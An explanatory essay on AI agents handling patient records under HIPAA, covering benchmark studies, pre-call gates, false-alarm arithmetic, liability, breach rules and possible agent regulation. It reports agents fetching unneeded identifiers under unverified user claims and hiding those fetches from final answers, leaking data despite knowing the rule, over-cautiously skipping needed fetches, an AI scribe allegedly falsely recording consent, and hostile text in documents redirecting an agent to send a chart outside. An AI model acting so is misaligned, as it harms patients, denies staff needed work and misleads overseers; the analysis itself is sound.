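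Language models have reduced the work of encoding policies as logical rules. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026), a model drafts a rule from a sentence of policy and an expert corrects it. The worked example, presented as a HIPAA rule, lets doctors read a record only if they are the patient's designated physician. HIPAA contains no such requirement, and a hospital that enforced it would lock out the doctor covering the night shift. So the expert has to check that the policy sentence reflects the law, as well as that the rule matches the sentence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that makes this easier, because each rule cites the legal clause it is based on and a separate program applies the rules.

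*PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the model only to answer narrow factual questions about a document, and ordinary logic combines the answers into a verdict. That division would suit HIPAA, but the published test used confidentiality contracts.

### Do language models know the rule?

The alternative is to give a language model the facts and ask whether HIPAA allows the disclosure. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained four small open models to do this, using 309 cases that GPT-4 invented, each based on one HIPAA clause, and tested them on real US court cases. One of them, Llama2-13B, was right 99.53% of the time about whether HIPAA applied to a case, and 76.64% of the time about whether the disclosure complied.

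The second figure is weaker than it looks. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused the same 214 cases and reported that 86 were permitted, 19 prohibited and 106 outside HIPAA, although these add up to 211. Fan's compliance test used the 107 cases that HIPAA covers, so a program that always answered "permitted" would have scored about 80%. Llama2-13B did beat such a program on a measure that gives permitted and prohibited cases equal weight, scoring about 65 out of 100. But it picked out the right clause only 53% of the time, so some of its correct verdicts rested on the wrong clause.

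Li and colleagues asked newer models to sort the cases into all three groups. These are each model's best results on the HIPAA cases:

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct question | 89.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With relevant passages of the law retrieved | 88.31% |
| QwQ-32B | Step-by-step reasoning | 88.31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct question | 80.84% |

The class that matters, "prohibited", is again the rare one. A program that sorted every other case perfectly but never answered "prohibited" would score about 90%, slightly above the best model. Today's models would very probably do better than the ones tested, but 19 violations are too few to measure a compliance checker precisely. The cases are also disputes that reached a court, and an agent's typical mistake, such as attaching one document too many, rarely does.

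The models were more accurate when the researchers gave them the five facts about the flow and the clauses that applied. Using a simple search to choose the clauses sometimes made the results worse on other laws. A hospital that has already encoded its rules can supply the right clause each time.

### Knowing the rule and keeping it

A model can say that a disclosure is unacceptable and then make it anyway. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with 493 situations drawn from US privacy law, research on vulnerable groups and a public survey. In one, an agent helps John write to his manager after reading a calendar that shows lunch with a recruiter. The researchers first asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. They then gave it the emails and calendar entries from the same situation and had it write the final message.

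| Model | Right answers | Leaks when acting | Leaks when told to protect privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 97.57% | 26.37% | 24.54% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.80% | 38.34% | 37.32% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.32% | 36.51% | 39.15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.44% | 21.30% | 20.49% |

The smallest model in the table showed the least knowledge but also leaked the least, partly because it was worse at the task. Telling the models to protect privacy hardly reduced leaks. The situations were deliberately difficult and mostly not medical, so the leak rates don't predict how often a hospital's agent would err, but they do show that a quiz on HIPAA is a poor test of how an agent will behave.

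These models are now very old. Later tests have also moved from judging stories to watching agents work, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites one on office agents in which larger models and deeper reasoning didn't solve the problem. The most relevant recent test is in *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), where Lee, Banerjee and Lee gave five models tools for reading 100 synthetic patient records. One tool returned only identifiers, such as names, addresses and social security numbers, which five of the nine tasks, including assessing blood-sugar control, didn't need. The identifiers were invented strings that the researchers could search for afterwards to see whether a model had fetched them and whether they appeared in its answer.

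Across 374,000 trials, the models differed greatly in how often they fetched identifiers that a task didn't need. Claude Opus 4.8 never did. GPT-5.5 did in 0.51% of trials when its prompt had no privacy instruction, in none when it had one, and in 20.9% when the prompt told it to gather everything. Across the three ordinary levels of instruction, from none to a strict policy, the rates were 10.5% for GPT-OSS-120b, 18.8% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

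The strict policy cut the rates for those three models to between 1.3% and 6.7%. The remaining cases came mostly from user pressure. With a plain request, the three models fetched unneeded identifiers about 1% of the time or less. When the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved every tool, the models fetched them 43% to 76% of the time. A busy employee could easily make that claim in good faith.

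Under the strict policy, between 48% and 93% of the unneeded fetches left no trace in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only that answer would have missed them. The extra data didn't clearly improve the answers.

Caution can also make an agent skip data it needs. Under the middle level of instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the fetches that the other four tasks needed, such as looking up a patient's insurance number.

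Lee and colleagues point out that judging every tool call separately is stricter than HIPAA, which mostly works through roles and policies. The test also separated identifiers from clinical facts, whereas real clinic letters mix them. The researchers ran the tests in May and June 2026, and several of the models now have successors.

### A check before each tool call

The same researchers tested three gates, which are checks that run after the agent proposes a tool call and before the tool returns anything. They ran the gates on 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strict policy, 1,356 of which were unnecessary.

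| Gate | Unneeded calls it allowed | Needed calls it blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro checking its own calls | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 checking them | 0% | 0.574% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule was perfect because it used the same list of tasks needing identifiers that the researchers used to mark the results. The two models also received the test for necessity in their instructions. The figures therefore measure how well a gate can apply a criterion that someone has already worked out, not whether a model can work out what an unfamiliar insurance form requires. The researchers didn't test hidden instructions in documents, or an agent that tries again after a refusal.

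The hospital can write down the criterion for Ruth's form, and once it has, the gate doesn't need a language model. *Privacy Conductor* takes a similar approach to document search, with the judgement fixed in labels beforehand so that no model takes part in the decision. A model is more useful when the request is in free text and someone has to work out what kind of task it is.

### A complete design and its test results

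Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare*, combine several of these ideas in one system. A request passes through four stages:

1. **Access rules.** A program compares facts about the user, the record, the action and the circumstances with written rules. One example lets a cardiologist read heart records of low sensitivity between 8 am and 6 pm. If an outside company runs the model, the program also checks for a business associate agreement.
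2. **Removal of identifiers.** Fixed patterns find items such as social security numbers, and a small language model finds names and other details in free text. The software replaces both with labels such as "[PatientName]".
3. **Checks during the session.** Software between the user and the model tracks the user's role, the patient's consent and the amount of PHI read so far. It ends the session if the patient revokes consent or a risk score gets too high.
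4. **A second removal, and a log.** The software cleans the model's answer and records each decision. It protects the log with hashes, short codes calculated from the entries, so that anyone who alters an entry leaves a mismatch.

Rules based on such facts are more precise than rules based only on job titles, which would give every billing agent the same access. But the published procedure allows a request as soon as one rule matches, and no prohibition can override that permission. Each rule would therefore have to list its own exceptions, including those for Part 2.

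The risk score can give the wrong result because it measures the volume and sensitivity of the data accessed, whereas the legal test is whether the access is needed. The software rates each item's sensitivity from 1 to 5, adds up the ratings and multiplies the sum by the number of accesses. A billing clerk's limit is 10. If Ruth's four items all have the lowest rating and the agent fetches them one at a time, the score is 4 × 4 = 16, and the software ends the session before the form is complete. If the agent opens only her addiction summary, which has the highest rating, the score is 5 × 1 = 5, and the software allows it.

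Removing identifiers doesn't suit this task either, because an insurer can't approve a monitor when placeholders have replaced the patient's name and condition. This method makes more sense for research or software testing.

To test identifier removal, the researchers had a language model add invented identifiers to 500 hospital discharge notes whose original identifiers had already been removed. The system found 97.6% of 2,350 items. At that rate it would have missed about 56, but the results list only three remaining. For the access rules, the researchers report 99.1% accuracy on 200 simulated requests, but no whole number of correct decisions out of 200 gives that percentage. Decisions took 12.3 milliseconds on average, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

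Neupane and colleagues describe this as work in progress, and they didn't run the system in a hospital or against someone trying to defeat it. They also didn't measure whether the access rules matched HIPAA, so the system could apply its rules perfectly and still break the law.

Even with better testing of each stage, an agent could pass every check and still infer Ruth's addiction by combining items it was allowed to read. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that nobody can yet state a privacy policy for an agent's whole task and guarantee its enforcement throughout. It adds that there is no settled definition of what would prove compliance, so a hospital can't be sure what to show an investigator.

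### False alarms

Even a very accurate checker produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a hospital's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 500 of them (0.5%) are improper. A checker that is right 99% of the time about both proper and improper actions will catch 495 of the improper ones and miss five. It will also flag 995 of the 99,500 proper ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

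If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the day's 1,490 alarms take about 124 hours, the work of nearly 16 full-time people. Those reviewers might start dismissing real alarms along with the false ones, as clinicians do when they see too many drug alerts.

The second column below shows a checker that is right 90% of the time, roughly the best score on the court cases. The third uses the 99% checker again, but fixed rules first clear 90,000 proper actions, such as coded queries on an approved list.

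| | 99% right | 90% right | 99% right, after fixed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improper actions caught | 495 | 450 | 495 |
| Improper actions missed | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 995 | 9,950 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 33% | 4% | 84% |

The fixed rules help so much because they keep routine work away from a checker that makes mistakes. A second checker of the same kind would help less than one might expect, because similar models are likely to misjudge the same actions.

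A false alarm takes up five minutes of a reviewer's time in an audit, which runs after the agent has acted, but it stops legitimate work in a gate, which runs before. With a gate, 995 false alarms could mean 995 delayed forms or unanswered questions from doctors. However, an audit runs too late to stop an addiction summary from reaching an insurer. It seems sensible to use a gate for labelled records and anything that leaves the hospital, and to audit most other reading afterwards. For treatment, a doctor should be able to override the gate by giving a reason, which the hospital can review later.

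The third column assumes that the fixed rules never clear an improper action. A hospital can test that assumption by having a person review a random sample of the cleared actions each week.

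## Liability and enforcement when software acts

No check stops every mistake, so an agent may eventually send a document like Ruth's addiction summary to an insurer. HIPAA can penalise only organisations and people, so the hospital, the vendor or both would have to answer for the agent's action. How much they might pay depends largely on what their staff knew or should have known about the agent. Ruth can't sue under HIPAA, so she would depend on regulators or other laws.

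### What the Office for Civil Rights can do

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) investigates complaints from patients and breach reports from organisations, and it can also open a review in response to a news story. In serious cases it usually negotiates a resolution agreement, in which the organisation agrees to make specific changes and often to pay money. OCR then monitors the organisation, generally for three years, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreements*.

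If negotiation fails, OCR can impose a civil money penalty. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* gives the organisation 90 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and OCR six years from the violation to start a case. OCR can also refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. It is a crime to knowingly obtain or disclose records in violation of HIPAA, so prosecutors would need to identify a person who used the agent for that purpose.

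The size of a penalty depends on the organisation's state of knowledge. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets these amounts:

| What the organisation knew | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It didn't know, and reasonable diligence wouldn't have told it | $145 | $73,011 |
| Reasonable cause: it knew or should have known, but without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 |
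| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |

In every row, an organisation can owe at most $2,190,294 for identical violations in one calendar year. These January figures still apply because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustments in April, as Verisk reports. In practice, OCR has used lower yearly caps for the first three rows since 2019. Accountable's *Recent HIPAA Violation Cases* lists them as $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000, before inflation. These lower caps are a discretionary policy that OCR could withdraw.

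"Reasonable diligence" means the care expected of a business trying to obey the law in similar circumstances. "Wilful neglect" means a conscious failure to comply or "reckless indifference" to the duty. Both tests concern people, because software has no knowledge in the legal sense.

Suppose the hospital tested its agent on old forms, limited its access and reviewed its logs every week, and the vendor changed the model without notice. If the agent attached Ruth's summary to a form the next morning, the hospital could plausibly say it couldn't have known. If instead the agent had attached stray documents for three months and nobody had looked at the log, the hospital would probably fall under reasonable cause. If an employee had reported the stray documents and the privacy officer had ignored her, OCR could call it wilful neglect.

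An organisation can therefore owe a penalty without being at fault, but HHS may not impose one if the violation wasn't due to wilful neglect and the organisation corrected it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The hospital can't undo the disclosure to the insurer's staff, so correction presumably means fixing the agent and having the insurer delete its copy. The 30 days can start before anyone notices the problem, so a hospital that never reads its agent's log could lose this defence.

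Agents also make the yearly cap more important, because an agent could repeat the same mistake 200 times in a morning, which would take a clerk weeks. HHS bases the number of violations on the nature of the duty, and counts a continuing violation once a day. Suppose an agent sends one unneeded document for each of 200 patients and HHS counts 200 violations. The minimum penalty for reasonable cause would be 200 × $1,461 = $292,200, but the lower cap would reduce that to about $146,000 after inflation. For uncorrected wilful neglect, the first 30 violations would reach the official cap, and the other 170 would add nothing under that provision.

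### "Agents" in law are people and companies

Section 160.402(c) makes a covered entity liable for violations by its "agents", including workforce members and business associates, when they act within the scope of their role. Business associates are liable for their own agents in the same way. Under the federal common law of agency, which the section follows, an agent is a person or company, rather than a piece of software, that acts on someone's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw.

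If the hospital runs the agent itself, OCR doesn't need to rely on section 160.402(c), because the disclosure is the hospital's own act, as it would be if a fax machine dialled the wrong number. An employer can sometimes show that an employee was acting outside the job, for example by selling records for his own profit. The hospital can't argue this about software, because the law doesn't treat software as having interests of its own.

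In Ruth's case a vendor runs the AI agent. The vendor is directly liable for its own violations as a business associate, and the hospital is also liable for them if the vendor is legally its agent. According to the law firm Hinshaw, a business associate agreement doesn't prevent this, and whether the vendor is an agent depends on the facts of the relationship. HHS said in 2013 that the main test is whether a hospital has the right to control how a contractor does the work, for example by giving instructions along the way. If the hospital can only change the contract or sue, the contractor is probably not its agent.

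A hospital that writes the vendor's search protocol and corrects its drafts is protecting Ruth, but it is also showing the control that would make it liable for the vendor's errors. This gives the hospital some incentive to supervise the vendor less. But a hospital that leaves everything to the vendor still has its own duty to limit what the vendor receives, and it would struggle to show reasonable diligence.

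HHS's 2013 commentary includes an example very close to Ruth's. A contractor that sends a health plan more than the minimum necessary for payment is probably acting within the scope of its agency, even if the hospital clearly told it not to. A written instruction never to attach addiction records would therefore not protect the hospital from liability for the vendor's mistake.

The liability of each party might look like this:

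| Party | Likely position if the addiction summary reaches the insurer |
| --- | --- |
| Hospital | Liable for giving the vendor the whole chart, and for the vendor's disclosure if the vendor is its legal agent |
| Vendor | Liable for the disclosure, and for failing to limit what its software read and sent |
| AI laboratory | Probably not liable, if it processed the text as its contract with the vendor allowed |
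| Employee who started the agent | Not subject to OCR's civil penalties, though the hospital may discipline her |
| Insurer | Not liable merely for receiving the summary, but answerable for what it does with it |

When OCR finds both the hospital and the vendor responsible, the regulation calls for a penalty against each. Their contract can set who reimburses whom, but it can't remove either one's liability to the government. The laboratory probably faces the least risk under HIPAA, even though it is best able to change how the model behaves.

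### Deciding whether a mistake is a breach

A violation and a breach are different things, and only a breach obliges the hospital to notify Ruth. Under eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, a breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The definition leaves out three kinds of mistake:

- unintentional access in good faith by a workforce member, or by another person acting under the organisation's authority and within its scope, if no improper use or disclosure follows;
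- an accidental disclosure between two authorised people at the same organisation or joint care arrangement, again with no improper use afterwards;
- a disclosure to someone who, the organisation believes in good faith, couldn't reasonably have kept the information.

If the agent opens the addiction summary by mistake and sends nothing, the good-faith exclusion does not cover the agent itself, which is neither a "workforce member or person". OCR could sensibly attribute the access to the employee who started the agent, or to the vendor. Otherwise, a harmless mistake would be a breach when software made it but not when a clerk did. But a hospital that configures its agent to load every chart in full can hardly call the access unintentional.

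If no exclusion applies, the incident is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised, based on at least four factors. The table applies these factors to the misdirected summary and to an attack in which hostile text makes the agent send Ruth's chart to a stranger.

| Factor | Summary sent to the insurer | Chart sent to a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
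| Nature of the information, and how easily it identifies the patient | An addiction history with Ruth's name on it | Whatever the agent could reach, with her name on it |
| Who received it | A health plan bound by HIPAA | An unknown person, probably hostile |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The insurer can check its logs | The hospital has to assume so |
| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | The insurer can delete the file and confirm this in writing | The hospital can do very little |

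None of the exclusions fits the addiction summary, because it left the hospital and the insurer's system can keep it. The insurer's own privacy duties help the hospital's case for not notifying Ruth, though the sensitivity of the record weakens it. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone at the insurer read the summary. The hospital has a decent case if the insurer's logs show that nobody opened the attachment before staff deleted it, but a much weaker one if a claims reviewer read it.

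The insurer may also use an agent to sort incoming forms. HIPAA's breach risk assessment covers whether information was "acquired or viewed", and "acquired" doesn't suggest a human reader. The agent might have copied details of Ruth's addiction into a case summary before anyone deleted the original, so the hospital should ask the insurer to check the agent's output and memory as well as the file. If the insurer can't say what its agent did, the hospital has not shown a low probability that the information was compromised and has to tell Ruth.

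The hospital's 60 days to notify the patient run from the day it discovers the breach, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The hospital is treated as knowing whatever its legal agents know. If the vendor is such an agent and notices the mistake on 1 December, the 60 days start that day, even if the vendor doesn't tell the hospital until January.

The summary is also subject to a second set of penalties, for violations of 42 CFR Part 2, the addiction-records rule. HHS lists amounts from a minimum of $103 for an unknowing violation to a maximum of $1,538,970 for uncorrected wilful neglect. The civil enforcement programme for Part 2 began on 16 February 2026 (McDonald Hopkins, *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*), so it is too new to show how OCR will treat a case like Ruth's.

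**Hostile text in a document.** An agent may follow an instruction hidden in a document, such as a referral letter, because language models can't always tell which text they should treat as instructions. If the hospital's agent sends Ruth's chart to an outside address for this reason, the hospital will almost certainly have to notify her. The notification duty covers only "unsecured" information, but encrypting the database wouldn't exempt the hospital, because the agent had permission to decrypt the chart and sent it in readable form.

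It is less clear whether the hospital disclosed the chart or a thief took it. In 2018 a judge ruled that M.D. Anderson, a Texas cancer centre, owed $4.3 million over a stolen laptop and two lost memory sticks. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the penalty in 2021, partly because it understood "disclosure" to mean an affirmative act rather than a loss. A hospital could argue that it, too, was the victim of a theft. OCR would reply that the hospital's own software addressed and sent the message, which looks like an affirmative act if software is an instrument of its user. OCR's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the question.

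The hospital's preparation matters more than that label. The Security Rule requires the hospital to analyse the risks to electronic PHI. Security specialists have warned about hostile text for years, so a hospital that connects an agent to patients' charts without considering that risk has probably broken the rule before any attack. A hospital that blocked unapproved recipients and tested the agent against hostile text, but still lost data to a new technique, could fairly claim reasonable diligence.

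### What OCR enforces in practice

Complaints to OCR rarely lead to a payment. In 2024 it received 30,256 new complaints and resolved 28,228, according to HHS. Nine of the complaint investigations, or about one in every 3,100 resolved complaints, ended in a payment, for a total of $1,180,781. The HIPAA Journal reports that OCR closed 17,466 complaints without opening an investigation. Many complaints concern organisations that HIPAA doesn't cover or conduct that it allows, so the low rate doesn't mean that OCR ignored thousands of proven violations. OCR also opened 730 compliance reviews that year, which can also lead to payments.

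For 2026, OCR promised to respond to the "HIPAA trends and compliance issues" that affect the public and the industry, in a statement that DataBreaches.Net published as *HHS OCR comments on its 2026 priorities*. Its own announcements are a more concrete guide:

| Type of case | Actions so far | Announcement that gives the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late or refused access to a patient's own records | 55 | Azul Vision, 27 August 2026 |
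| Ransomware | 21 | OSF Healthcare, 29 July 2026 |
| Missing or poor risk analysis | 14 | Spencer Gifts' employee health plans, 18 June 2026 |

The rows overlap because one case can count as both ransomware and risk analysis. In the OSF announcement, HHS (2026) quoted OCR as saying that an accurate risk analysis is legally required and necessary for preventing ransomware. HHS also described the Azul Vision case, in which a patient asked the eye-care company for her records in January 2023, complained in April and received them in January 2025. The company paid $50,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. The HIPAA Journal's *Azul Vision Settles HIPAA Right of Access Case for $50,000* lists the settlement as OCR's ninth financial penalty of 2026.

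OCR seems never to have penalised anyone over an AI system. No title on its list of settlements and penalties from 2008 to August 2025 mentions one, and the 2026 actions above concern ransomware, weak risk analysis and slow access. This is poor evidence that agents are behaving well, because cases can take years. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) recounts that Lehigh Valley Health Network reported a ransomware attack in May 2023 and settled in October 2026. At that pace, a settlement over a mistake an agent made this month would appear in 2030.

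OCR could apply the duties it enforced in older cases to an organisation's use of an agent without any new rule. It has acted against organisations that left a former employee's access open, lacked audit controls, or gave records to a contractor without an agreement. In 2023 it settled a case for $240,000 in which hospital security guards had browsed patients' charts.

The amounts OCR collects may not deter a large company. According to HHS's *Enforcement Data*, OCR settles for a percentage of the penalties it could impose because it wants organisations to spend money on fixing the underlying problem. Lehigh Valley paid OCR $800,000, although the attackers had posted sensitive clinical photographs of patients online. It had already agreed to pay about 80 times as much, $65 million, to settle a class action by the patients.

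### State attorneys general and private lawsuits

Since 2009, state attorneys general have been able to sue over HIPAA violations that affect their residents. HIPAA allows damages of only up to $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same requirement in these suits, so states often add claims under their consumer-protection laws. These laws can apply directly to AI companies. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about the accuracy of its generative AI product, which it sold to hospitals to summarise patients' charts. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to disclose more about the product's limits.

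HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so they have to sue under another law. In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that HIPAA doesn't block a negligence claim under state law and can help define the care a provider owes. If Ruth brought such a claim, HIPAA's limits would be evidence of what the hospital should have done. She would still have to prove harm, which is hard if the insurer deleted the summary within a day.

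California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act partly removes that difficulty. A patient can claim $1,000 for a negligent release of her records without proving any loss. But California appeals courts have required evidence that an unauthorised person viewed the records. If only the insurer's agent read Ruth's summary, the insurer could argue that no person had viewed it. A court might accept that argument if the software only stored the file, but it should be more reluctant to do so if the agent used Ruth's addiction to recommend a refusal.

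The best-known lawsuit over AI in the examination room also relies on California law, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. In late November 2025, patient Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over Abridge software that records visits and drafts the doctor's notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that Saucedo learned of the recording by reading the notes of his visit. According to KPBS (2025), the lawsuit also alleges that the software falsely noted in charts that patients had been told about the recording and "consented".

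That allegation matters most for agents, because a false note about consent could mislead any person or program that later relied on the chart. If the allegation is true, the hospital's record would be evidence against the hospital, or would wrongly protect it if nobody checked the note.

Saucedo wants to represent a class of patients, and ArcaMax reports that the suit cites state damages of $5,000 per violation. At that rate, 1,000 recorded visits would come to $5 million, more than twice HIPAA's yearly cap. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. No court seems to have publicly ruled on the merits.

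According to TechTarget, a similar proposed class action followed in federal court on 8 April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which also used Abridge. The law firm Alston & Bird says the suit mainly alleges violations of California's wiretapping law, the state's medical-confidentiality act and the Federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim looks harder to win because federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, unless it is made to commit a crime or civil wrong.

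The HIPAA Journal notes that a lawsuit over Abridge's recordings doesn't allege a HIPAA violation, and that HIPAA doesn't require consent for such contracted work. A hospital can therefore comply with HIPAA and still lose a lawsuit under a state recording law. Recording laws won't help Ruth, though, because the hospital's agent read her chart and didn't listen to a conversation.

### Do agents need rules of their own?

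One view is that existing duties are enough, because someone always operates the agent. HIPAA already requires that operator to limit access, assess risks, keep logs and report breaches, whatever technology it uses. Special rules for agents would have to define which programs count, and an organisation might relabel its software to avoid them. Such rules could also encourage the idea that the agent, rather than its operator, is responsible for its mistakes.

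This argument is right about who should pay but weaker on whether anyone will notice a violation. OCR relies heavily on complaints and breach reports. Ruth can't complain about a document she doesn't know an agent read, and the hospital can't report a disclosure it never noticed. HIPAA's penalties also don't apply to operators the law doesn't cover, such as the maker of Ruth's own assistant. And in a chain of vendor, laboratory and cloud host, the company accountable to the hospital may not know why the model acted as it did.

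People who want rules for agents can propose at least three kinds.

Registration would put each agent on an official list with its operator's name, its version and a contact. A hospital that received a request from an unknown agent could then look up its operator within seconds. Hospitals already register the software that connects to their servers, so a shared list might save them work. But registration would not show that an agent is safe, and a dishonest operator could register too.

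Certification would require an agent to pass tests before it could read patients' records. The tests might check whether it fetches data it doesn't need, or obeys hostile instructions in the text it reads. It is hard to decide what to certify, because the same model is fairly safe behind a tool that returns four items from a chart and much less safe with access to the whole chart and an email account. Vendors also change models every few months, so a certificate could soon describe a product that no longer exists. Retesting after every change would be expensive for small vendors and might delay security fixes.

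An incident-reporting rule would require operators to tell a regulator when an agent did something it shouldn't have. HIPAA already requires reports of breaches, but not of blocked attempts or of disclosures that the hospital judged to carry a low risk. Medical-device makers have a wider duty. They must report certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt. A similar rule for agents would let HHS spot a fault shared by 50 hospitals before it caused a serious breach at any of them.

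Reporting also has drawbacks. Operators might log less if every logged error created paperwork, and the reports could contain PHI or help attackers learn what works. HHS could reduce both problems by asking for short reports without patients' details and by not using an honest report of a near miss as the sole basis for a penalty.

Of the three, incident reports seem the best place to start. HHS could add questions to the breach reports it already collects, asking whether software chose the information or the recipient, which product and version did so, and which check failed. The answers would show whether agents cause enough distinct problems to justify certification. Registration is worth adding for outside agents that contact hospitals, since a hospital has no contract with their operators and may not know who those operators are.
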